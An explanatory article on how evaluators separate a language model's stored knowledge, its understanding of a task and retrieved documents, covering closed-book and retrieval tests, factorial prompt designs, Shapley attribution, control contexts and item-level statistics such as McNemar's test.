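# Separating stored knowledge, task understanding and retrieved documents in language model evaluation

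## Where a correct answer can come from

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers measure such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or texts whose correct answers are already known, and they usually report the share that the model gets right. Nobody can tell from that share alone how the model reached its answers. It may have learned the relevant fact in training, it may understand the question and the permitted answers well, or the tester may have given it a document containing the answer. Separating these possibilities requires experiments that rely on a few concepts from question answering and from the way social scientists classify text.

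### One news report, three routes

Political scientists turn news into data by labelling who did what to whom. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence about Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist who staged a 24-hour hunger strike in prison to protest against abuses by the security forces. The correct label under the paper's labelling scheme is PROTEST. If Sidhoum had only announced the hunger strike, the correct label would be THREATEN, and if he had ended it after negotiations, it would be YIELD.

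A vaguer headline about "Sidhoum's hunger strike" might leave open whether the strike has begun. A model could still answer PROTEST if its training data included accounts of the real strike, or if the prompt included a second report that Sidhoum has been refusing food since Monday. If the headline clearly refers only to an announcement, the model needs neither of these, but it does need the rule that an announced protest counts as a threat. It may have that rule from the prompt or from training.

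These correct answers all look the same in a results table, but the different ways of reaching them can produce different answers when the case changes. A model that relies on its memory of the real strike will probably answer PROTEST for the announced version too, which is wrong.

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can use from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without finding it in the prompt. *Task understanding* is the model's grasp of the question and of what each permitted answer or label means. *External context* is factual material added to the prompt at test time, such as retrieved documents or search results.

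### How facts get into the weights

A language model learns facts during pretraining, without anyone entering them one by one. The model assigns a probability to each next word given the words before it, and when the actual next word gets too little probability, training adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Repeatedly predicting the word after "The capital of France is" leaves something in the network that works like a stored fact.

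*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealized picture of what that something might be. Each layer adds to a running list of numbers that represents the current word. When "Jordan" comes right after "Michael", a layer combines the two into a feature for the person, and the weights leading out of that feature add associated facts such as "plays basketball". Real networks are messier. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) located recall mainly in early feed-forward layers for most GPT-family models, but in early attention layers (the parts that carry information between words) for most Qwen models. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that removing most of the feed-forward neurons her group studied barely changed the model's predictions, contrary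 to what earlier work had assumed. Most testers therefore have no practical way to read a model's knowledge off its weights and have to ask it questions.

How much a model recalls depends heavily on its size and on how often a subject comes up in training. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against real catalogues. They fitted recall quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

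quality = σ(α·log₁₀P + β·log₁₀S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters (weights), S the number of scholarly works on the topic, as a stand-in for its frequency in the training data, and σ an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other letters are fitted constants. Across 16 models these two quantities explained 60% of the variation. A benchmark about famous events thus leaves much more room for memory than one about obscure ones.

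The word "use" in the definition of parametric knowledge matters because a model can learn a fact and still fail to produce it when the request is worded differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, gave two models identical training on invented facts of the form "The capital of X is Y." Beforehand, one model had seen other facts phrased in five different ways, and the other had seen those same facts only as plain statements. Both then completed the trained sentence almost perfectly. When the request was "- Capital of X:" instead, the model that had seen varied phrasings produced the capital 97.7% of the time, and the other never did. Since both models had the same training on the new facts, the gap must come from the phrasings they had seen earlier.

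A model can also stop answering questions about a fact correctly while its weights retain some information about it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), the model no longer correctly answered any test question about some facts after further training on repeated statements of newer ones. It still retained about 69% of the initial increase in the probability it assigned to the original statements of those facts. A wrong answer without documents is therefore weak evidence that the weights hold nothing about the fact.

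### How a prompt steers a model

A prompt changes a model's internal state, from which it computes the next word, but not its weights. The same model can therefore translate in one conversation and label news reports in the next. Besides an instruction, a prompt often contains *demonstrations*, or solved examples of the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a study of OpenAI's GPT-3, established the terms for how many demonstrations a prompt contains. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit, which at the time was typically 10 to 100.

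Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled parts of 12 models to see what few-shot performance depends on. It depended mostly on components that compute a compact encoding of the task from the demonstrations, and less on components that find and copy matching words. Whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it already met in training is a separate question, and *The Prompt Report* (2024) notes that the terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" were meant to stay neutral on it.

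In a labelling task, the prompt also determines how precisely the labels are defined. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish three degrees of precision. The tester can give only the word "protest", add a dictionary entry, or write a *stipulative definition*, which is one made for the project. For example, ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence, defines a protest as an in-person public demonstration by three or more people who are not themselves violent. If the prompt gives only the word, the model has to rely on whatever sense of "protest" it learned in pretraining.

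### From closed-book tests to retrieval

The idea of treating a language model as a store of facts took shape in 2019. That year, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, Google's BERT-large averaged 32.3%, close to the 33.8% of a conventional system that was given sentences stating the facts. Always guessing the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22.0%, so not every correct answer was a recalled fact. However, each type of fact had only one hand-written template, and another wording might have drawn out more correct answers, so Petroni and colleagues called their figures a lower bound.

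Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used real questions instead of fill-in-the-gap sentences and named the method *closed-book* question answering. The model gets only the question, so it must rely on what it learned in training. *Open-book* testing lets it consult documents or a search tool. Their T5 models, after additional training on question-answer pairs, improved steadily with size on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, from 29.1% for 220 million parameters to 50.1% for 11 billion. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) still uses the closed-book format, with short factual questions for models without tools.

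*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) separates questions about the world ("Who is the current president?") from questions about a particular text ("What did the narrator mean by...?"). Removing the document gives a fair test of a model's memory only for questions about the world.

*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, means fetching documents relevant to a question and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever converts the question and every passage into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors fit the question best. A generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, then reads the question together with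 each passage. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer after reading it. This method scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, against 36.6% for a closed-book T5 with 11 billion parameters. Many later systems skip the sum and paste the top passages into a single prompt.

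### Accuracy and F1

*Accuracy* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. Open questions require a judgment about what counts as correct, and strict matching against a reference answer can reject correct answers. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong, only 62% were actually wrong. The rest were correct but worded differently, correct but missing from the answer key, or replies to questions that cannot be answered without knowing the date or the source article.

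Accuracy also flatters a model when one label dominates. Take 100 reports, 90 of them PROTEST and 10 THREATEN. A model that always answers PROTEST has 90% accuracy and is useless for finding threats. F1 catches this by combining two quantities for each label. *Precision* is the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, *recall* is the share of the label's true cases that the model finds, and

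F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The lazy model gets an F1 of 0.95 for PROTEST and 0 for THREATEN, so its *macro-F1*, the plain average over labels, is 0.47. He and colleagues found that the macro-F1 of four open models rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with full definitions, rules and examples.

In question answering, F1 usually measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and a reference answer. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3 had an F1 score of 81.5 with no demonstrations, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several.

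### Why the split matters

People usually want a model for things other than benchmark questions, such as a company's contracts, last week's events, or a category they have defined in their own way. If the model answered the benchmark from memory, its score is a poor guide to how well it will do on any of these.

The clearest numbers come from Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a Google suite with separate tests for answering from memory, answering with a search tool and sticking to a supplied document. Three of the 2025 models compare as follows (accuracy in %):

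| Model | From memory | With search | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 29.0 | 74.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5 mini's score for recall from memory was about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its score with search was higher. The columns use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores in two columns does not measure how much search helps. The models' ranking within each column is still informative, and it changes from column to column.

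Memory can also inflate scores on a test that seems to measure how well a model uses documents. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) first had models judge claims without evidence, and every model beat chance on every dataset. Adding *gold* evidence (text known to settle the claim) raised accuracy by at most 0.20. A firm that used the with-evidence score to predict accuracy on its own unpublished files would be counting on help from memory that the model cannot have there.

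The accuracy of answers about recent events can depend heavily on the age of the documents. Lewis and colleagues asked their system about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. It named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly when it used Wikipedia from 2018, but only 4% when it used the 2016 version.

Redefined categories pose a different problem, because the correct answer changes with the definition. CAMEO, the older scheme on which He and colleagues' labels build, treats a hunger strike as protest. ACLED explicitly excludes it, as Halterman and Keith show, and *Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes a dataset on violence in Pakistan that leaves out all non-violent protests. Knowledge about Sidhoum doesn't help a model determine which project's definition to use.

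### Where the categories overlap

Parametric knowledge, task understanding and external context can overlap. A label definition and a news report are both text in the prompt, but the definition helps set which answer counts as correct, while the report supplies evidence about the case. The same technique can deliver either one. When He and colleagues tested RAG, their system retrieved definitions, examples and rules from the codebook rather than news about the event, so any gain in that condition belongs under task understanding. Conversely, a demonstration meant to explain the task can also supply information about the case if it mentions the people in the test item.

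Reading a document also takes stored knowledge. A model that has never learned that refusing food in protest is a hunger strike will learn little from the second report on Sidhoum. Documents can also help a model recall what it already stores. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another of their tests, once the system had written the first word of a Hemingway title, it seemed to complete the title from its weights, with little help from any particular passage.

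Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, sort questions into four cases: the document suffices, the document and the weights each hold part of the answer, only the weights help, or neither does. The sorting differs for every model because each has its own training data, so the researchers tried to equalise the models by training them on the same product descriptions. Accuracy on this material rose from 13.3% to 38.3% for one model and from 15.0% to 43.3% for another, but both still failed to learn, or at least to use, most of it.

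Researchers in this area therefore have to specify exactly what they vary, including each piece of text they add or remove. Describing a condition as "with a codebook" is not precise enough. He and colleagues' fullest prompt adds worked examples, notes on neighbouring labels and rules for announced or completed acts to their short prompt all at once, and they credit the improvement to the whole package rather than to any single part.

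## How comparing prompts separates the three contributions

Researchers measure what a piece of text contributes by asking a model the same questions with and without it and comparing the scores. This works for label definitions and documents, which are in the prompt, but not for parametric knowledge, because nobody can remove the facts from a model's weights without damaging its ability to read. Researchers have to either measure that knowledge on its own, by asking questions without documents, or make it useless, for example by renaming everyone in a story so that nothing the model remembers applies.

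### Four prompts instead of two

A prompt can include definitions, documents, both or neither, and S is the score under each of these four prompts. The gain from definitions is S(definitions) − S(neither), and the gain from documents is S(documents) − S(neither). S(neither) reflects the model's memory, but also its understanding of the question and the label names, and some lucky guesses.

A *full factorial design* runs every combination of the things a tester varies. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes one with three versions each of a prompt's format, persona and urgency, which makes 27 conditions. The reason to run them all is that effects may not add up. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses the word *interaction* for the case where one change alters how well another works. For definitions and documents,

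interaction = S(both) − S(definitions) − S(documents) + S(neither)

Here is an invented example, with accuracy in percent:

| | No documents | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| No definitions | 50 | 60 |
| Definitions | 62 | 66 |

Definitions alone add 12 points and documents alone add 10. If the gains were additive, the fullest prompt would score 72. It scores 66, so the interaction is 66 − 62 − 60 + 50 = −6.

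A negative interaction often means that the two texts fix some of the same mistakes. For example, if the model mislabels the vague headline about Sidhoum's hunger strike, a rule that unclear cases count as PROTEST would correct the answer. So would a second report that Sidhoum has been refusing food since Monday, but including both texts would gain no more on that headline than including one. The interaction can also be positive, for instance when a document describes the event in detail but the model can't choose a label without the project's definition.

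In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without a codebook (the project's document of label definitions and rules), and with and without demonstrations (solved examples). Demonstrations take the place of retrieved documents here, but the arithmetic is the same. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama 3.3 70B had a weighted F1 (the average over labels, with common labels counting more) of 0.591 with label names alone, 0.704 with the codebook, 0.808 with demonstrations and 0.806 with both. Adding the codebook raised the score by 0.113 without demonstrations, but made no measurable difference with them (−0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to +0.005). The interaction is the difference between these two changes, −0.115, so testing the codebook in only one setting would have given a misleading estimate of its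 effect in the other.

### What a ladder credits

Many studies run fewer conditions, starting with a short prompt and adding one thing at a time. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026), for instance, starts with the names of the codes, then adds their definitions, then other annotators' examples. No prompt in this sequence includes the examples without the definitions.

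In the invented example, a ladder that adds definitions first attributes 12 points to definitions and 4 to documents, while one that adds documents first attributes 10 to documents and 6 to definitions. Both ladders go from 50 to 66, and both correctly describe their own steps. The results differ because the two contributions overlap by 6 points, which are counted toward whichever ingredient is added first. With a positive interaction, the extra points are counted toward the last one instead. *Concorde* (2025) shows the same problem with the speed of computer chips. When its researchers shrink a chip's queue for memory reads and then its caches, nearly all the slowdown appears to come from the caches. Shrinking the caches first gives a very different breakdown for the same chip.

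One remedy is to average over all possible orders. The result is the *Shapley value*, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses it to explain why two financial forecasts differ. For k ingredients, the value of ingredient i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! · (k − |T| − 1)! / k! ] · [ S(T with i) − S(T) ]

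The sum runs over every set T of the other ingredients, including the empty set. |T| is the number of ingredients in T. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the ingredients in T come before i. With two ingredients, each fraction is one half. Definitions get (12 + 6)/2 = 9 points and documents get (10 + 4)/2 = 7. Shapley values always add up to the total change, which here is the 16-point rise.

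With two ingredients, the Shapley value is what statisticians call the *main effect*, the average difference an ingredient makes across the other conditions. *Mind the instructions* (2023) estimates main effects in this sense, with a regression over all combinations of several prompt features. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* uses the term differently. Its interaction formula takes each main effect "in isolation", which would give 12 and 10 here.

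The average removes the arbitrary order, but it also removes information that a practitioner needs. These three invented systems all have Shapley values of 9 for definitions and 7 for documents:

| System | Neither | Definitions | Documents | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 62 | 60 | 66 | −6 |
| B | 50 | 59 | 57 | 66 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 52 | 50 | 66 | +14 |

A team that already supplies documents would gain 6 points by adding definitions with system A, 9 with B and 16 with C. In system C, documents have no effect without definitions. Reporting all four scores avoids the problem, because readers can calculate any of these quantities from them. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which measures the effect of adjectives in prompts, has another solution for larger designs. It recalculates one adjective's Shapley value with a second adjective always present, and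 the change shows how the two interact.

The main obstacle to testing every combination is the number of conditions, which is 2ᵏ for k ingredients. Definitions, documents and demonstrations require eight, which is usually manageable. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* varies five features of model training, and testing all 32 combinations would have meant training 32 models before any repeats. The researchers instead trained a balanced selection of 16. Some effects always occur together in the selected runs, so researchers can't separate them using the results, a problem called *aliasing*.

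### Control contexts

Besides adding content, documents make a prompt longer, change its layout, and put more text between the instructions and the answer. A *control context* matches the documents in length and form but lacks their useful content. Suppose that in the invented example, irrelevant text of equal length raises accuracy from 50 to 52. Then only 60 − 52 = 8 of the 10 points gained with the documents come from their content.

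Irrelevant text can improve a model's answers. The blog post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes experiments in which models had to answer mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of a set of competition problems. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem, it solved 51.0%, and 300 words of dummy Latin helped just as much. The effect varies between models. On arithmetic problems, appending the numbers from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7% but lowered that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53.2% to 31.8%. A correction measured on one model therefore can't be applied to another.

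When extra text in the prompt lowers accuracy, leaving out a control can make useful content look harmful. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model reads several candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and then writes its own answer. As a control, the model was given solutions to unrelated problems, and its accuracy was 16.4 points lower than when it solved the problem afresh. Accuracy with relevant solutions was 4.5 points higher than with unrelated ones, though the interval, from −1.8 to +11.8, includes zero. Without the control, a tester would have seen only a drop of about 12 points and might have blamed the relevant solutions. The unrelated solutions also affected which wrong answers the model gave, since 104 of the 192 wrong answers in the control matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

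Equal length is thus not enough to define a good control. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a fact such as a secret code in up to 32,000 tokens of other text and asked small models to find it. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave these results:

| Text around the fact | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence | 32,000 | 0.96–0.99 |
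| The same text, masked so that the model can't attend to it | 32,000 | 0.48–0.54 |
| Other statements of codes, some contradicting the right one | 8,000–32,000 | 0.11–0.21 |

The middle row is relevant to a dispute about whether length alone harms performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) masked all the distracting text, still found losses of at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, and concluded that length alone was harmful. Liu attributes this to masking, which leaves long gaps between word positions that models never see in training. In Liu's retrieval task, where the filler was left visible, length had almost no effect. That is persuasive for finding a stated fact, but it comes from one synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, even visible padding could lower scores. Adding 4,096 tokens of blank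 space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text of the same length cut it only to 57.5%.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, compared real demonstrations with random tokens of equal length. In Llama 3.3 70B, the random tokens changed the model's internal state 79% as much as the real demonstrations did. Ovcharov notes that random text differs from real text in vocabulary and syntax as well as in usefulness. A closer match is real content in the wrong place, one of the placebos that *Form, Not Content?* (2026) defines. In a retrieval test, that would mean giving each question another question's documents.

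Mishra and colleagues included a control of this kind. With the codebook in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.704 on the Pakistani reports without demonstrations, 0.732 with 20 randomly chosen ones and 0.806 with the 20 most similar to the report being labelled. So 0.028 of the gain came from having any demonstrations, and 0.074 from having similar ones. Random demonstrations still show real texts with correct labels, so some of the 0.028 may come from useful content.

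### When the gain comes from averaging

Sometimes a new condition changes the procedure as well as the text. The best-known case is from image classification with CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into vectors in a shared space. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with texts such as "a photo of a waffle" and picking the class whose text is most similar. An extension called DCLIP has a language model write several descriptions of each class, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and averages their similarities to the picture. This raised accuracy, and the natural explanation was that the descriptions supplied knowledge about what each class looks like.

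*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced the generated descriptions with random words and strings of characters. Average accuracy on eight datasets was 57.34% with the class name alone, 58.56% with the generated descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. The gain could come from averaging alone, because each description repeats the class name in a slightly different sentence, and averaging over many of them makes the result less dependent on any one phrasing.

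Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, designed a test that blocks this route. Only one text per class may contain the class name. The others are bare descriptions, so that apple pie gets "An image of apple pie", "crispy brown crust" and "graham cracker crust". The score for class c and image x is

s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) · Σ w(d) · φ(d, x)

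where D(c) is the set of texts for the class, φ the similarity between a text and the image, and w(d) a weight. The named text has its own adjustable weight, and the descriptions share a total weight of 1. Random strings can no longer help by repeating the name. Accuracy in percent was:

| Dataset | Class name only | Generated descriptions, name in every text | Generated descriptions, name in one text | Selected descriptions, name in one text |
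|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 61.87 | 62.22 | 61.99 | 62.57 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 51.69 | 52.55 | 51.79 | 53.80 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.92 | 47.33 | 43.31 | 49.89 |
| Flowers102 | 62.81 | 62.17 | 62.97 | 66.37 |

On the first three datasets, most of the gain from generated descriptions disappears when the class name appears in only one text. Ma and colleagues report the best weight for each method, and a large weight on the name reduces the method to plain CLIP, so even the small remaining gains are somewhat overstated. The drop fits the averaging explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because a phrase like "a round shape" may also be less informative to CLIP without the word "waffle" next to it.

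The last column shows that well-chosen descriptions can help. For each class, Ma and colleagues used a few labelled images to choose five descriptions that set it apart from the classes CLIP confuses it with. With the class name's weight at zero, CLIP classified 50.16% of ImageNet images correctly using these descriptions, against 11.65% with the generated ones and 0.08% with randomly assigned ones. But the labelled images added information that was not used to produce the generated descriptions. When the same selection method drew on a random pool, accuracy was still 66.12% on Flowers102, almost as high as with real descriptions, but it fell to 40.82% on EuroSAT. This is clear evidence that the meaning of the text matters for EuroSAT's satellite images, but much weaker evidence that it matters for the flowers.

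In language model evaluation, a control also has to follow the same procedure. If the condition with definitions combines answers from five prompts, the condition without them should also combine five.

### Going item by item

Two systems can have the same average gain and behave very differently on individual questions. Suppose a model answers 100 invented questions once closed-book and once open-book:

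| | Open-book right | Open-book wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book right | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Closed-book wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The net gain is 65 − 40 = 25 points, because adding the documents turns 30 wrong answers into correct ones and 5 correct answers into wrong ones. The *rescue rate* is the share of closed-book failures that become correct, 30 of 60, or 50%. The *harm rate* is the share of closed-book successes that become wrong, 5 of 40, or 12.5%. The 35 questions that the model answers correctly both with and without the documents remain ambiguous, because it may have read the answer in the document or recalled it as before.

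The two rates have different denominators, so the net gain depends on how much the model knew beforehand. If a is closed-book accuracy, r the rescue rate and h the harm rate, then

net gain = (1 − a) · r − a · h

Here the change in score is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.25. On questions about more famous subjects, where the model already gets 90% right, the same rates would give 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.125 = −0.06, so documents would lower the score. The break-even point is a = r/(r + h), which is 80% at these rates. The rates may differ on another set of questions, but the formula shows why documents can raise a model's score in one team's test and lower the same model's score in another team's test on a better-known topic.

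The calculation requires each question's answer under both conditions, and a fixed starting point. *RAG-Stress* (2026) sorts questions once for each model, by whether it answers them correctly closed-book, and keeps that division for all later tests, so mistakes the model already made without documents don't count as damage. Harm rates can vary within a single benchmark. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), a system drafts an answer and may then revise it with retrieved passages. Revision made 16.5% of correct drafts wrong when no passage contained a known correct answer, but 2.7% when at least three did.

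Could 30 rescued and 5 spoiled questions be a fluke? The usual check is *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It ignores the 65 questions whose result stayed the same, because they carry no information about a difference between the conditions. If documents made no difference overall, each of the 35 changed questions would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b for the rescued and c for the spoiled questions, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

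χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

That is 24²/35 = 16.5, far above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. When few items change, an exact version of the test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, computes the coin-toss probability directly. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 is about 0.00002.

The test doesn't measure the size of the effect, and its result depends on the total number of answers that changed. If the documents had corrected 45 wrong answers and made 20 right answers wrong, the net gain would still be 25 points, but χ² would fall to 8.9. The result also depends on how "correct" is defined. *ROZA Graphs* (2026) compares a new retrieval system with a standard one on 1,100 questions. The new system answered 60 questions correctly that the standard one got wrong, and the reverse happened on 21, which gives a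 χ² of 17.8. An answer counts as correct if its word overlap with the reference is at least 0.8, and most of the 21 answers fell just below that threshold because of their wording.

A confidence interval is usually more informative than a significance test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference in score for each question and taking the standard error of those differences. In the example, 30 questions have a difference of +1, 5 have −1 and 65 have 0. The standard error is 5.4 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 14 to 36 points. Treating the two runs as if they used different questions would widen the interval to between 12 and 38 points. Miller also warns that answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for this tripled the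 standard error.

The same method works for an interaction, with the four scores for each item combined as in the formula above, but the result is much noisier. If answers under the four prompts were independent, the interaction of −6 in the first example would have a margin of error of ±19 points with 100 items, and reducing it to ±6 would take about 1,000 items. Answers to the same item usually agree across prompts, which reduces the margin, but a benchmark large enough to detect a gain from documents may still be far too small to show whether definitions change that gain.

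### Guessing, ceilings and wording

A score also has to be compared with the *chance level*, the accuracy of blind guessing. If a model can answer some questions and guesses blindly on the rest, the share it can answer is (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance). By this formula, a model that scores 50% can answer about 33% of the questions if each has four options, and none if each has two. The formula is only a rough guide, because a model that can rule out some options guesses better than chance.

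Guessing distorts rescue and harm rates even more. If a model guesses at random on four-option questions, both closed-book and open-book, 25% of its wrong answers will become right (the rescue rate) and 75% of its right answers will become wrong (the harm rate), even though the documents had no effect. Testers can estimate this distortion by running the closed-book prompt twice and counting how many answers change.

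At the other end of the scale, a ceiling limits how much scores can rise. A model with 95% closed-book accuracy can gain at most 5 points from documents. A ceiling can also create an interaction by itself. In the first example, the gains from definitions and documents would add up to a score of 72. If errors in the answer key kept every score below 70, the interaction would be below −2 even if the two texts never fixed the same mistake. Such errors do occur. In their data on American protests, Mishra and colleagues found 40 identical training texts with conflicting labels.

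Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison is statistically significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

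Miller calculates that if the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against turning off the randomness instead of repeating questions. A question that the model gets right 51% of the time would then count as fully right, and one at 49% as fully wrong. In a true-or-false example, this triples the part of the variance that repeats can't remove.

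Repeating the test or adding questions won't help if the prompts differ in a way the tester overlooked. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the instruction sentence changes depending on what the prompt supplies, so they caution that comparing their codebook-only and demonstration-only prompts doesn't isolate the effect of definitions. Their usual codebook prompt for party manifestos also lists only the 30 most relevant of 49 categories, while the prompt with label names lists all 49. A shorter list could help by itself, so for the direct comparison they included all 49 in both prompts.

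Even a well-controlled comparison holds only for the wording it used. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* repeats part of its analysis with the key instruction moved to the end of the prompt, and again with the instruction rewritten as a persona. *Mind the instructions* treats such choices as further factors in its design and counts how many interactions each one has. Someone testing definitions and documents can also vary the wording by running all four conditions in two or three phrasings. If definitions add 12 points in one phrasing and 3 in another, the report should give the phrasing with each score.

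## Testing what a model knows without documents

To measure parametric knowledge directly, a tester has to decide which questions to ask, how to word the prompt, how many answers to collect, how to grade them, and how to handle questions the model declines to answer. Each decision can change the score even if the model's weights stay the same.

### Choosing questions and grading answers

Closed-book questions usually have a short answer that doesn't change over time. OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions that were hard for the leading models of the time. The set was lopsided, since 119 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded and roughly a third of all answers were dates. For *SimpleQA Verified*, researchers at Google cut the set to 1,000 questions. They kept only one question per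 source, removed near-duplicates and ambiguous items, balanced the topics, and dropped questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their content. A typical remaining question is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in 2017–18.

The memory test in Google's FACTS suite uses questions that reflect the interests of many users. Cheng and colleagues required Wikipedia to support every answer, so that the facts were probably in the models' training data. They also kept only questions that were difficult for models.

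Selecting questions for difficulty makes the absolute score hard to interpret. As *SimpleQA Verified* removed conflicting answers and allowed a margin of error on numbers, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. It then fell to 55.6% when the paper discarded 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly. A score of 55% on this test therefore doesn't mean that a model knows 55% of any natural body of facts. The ranking of models is easier to interpret, although questions picked because particular models failed them may be unfair to those models.

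Testers switch off search because models score nearly perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified* when they can use it. Some testers collect one answer per question, while others collect several and grade the most frequent one.

Another language model then grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader for *SimpleQA Verified* accepts a hesitant answer if the tested model commits to it in the end. If the response lists possible answers without choosing one, the grader marks it as not attempted, because otherwise a model could raise its score by naming every candidate. For numbers, the answer key gives an accepted range. For example, the recorded number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

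### Guesses and refusals

Models differ greatly in how often they attempt an answer. These are results from *SimpleQA Verified* for four models available in 2025, in percent:

| Model | Attempted | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
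| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 54.1 | 28.3 |

Claude Opus 4 had much lower overall accuracy than GPT-4o, but it declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. It would have matched GPT-4o's accuracy by getting about 24% of those right. It is unknown whether it could have done so. Its 54.1% accuracy on the questions it attempted (fourth column) isn't a reliable guide, because a model that declines often probably answers the questions that are easiest for it.

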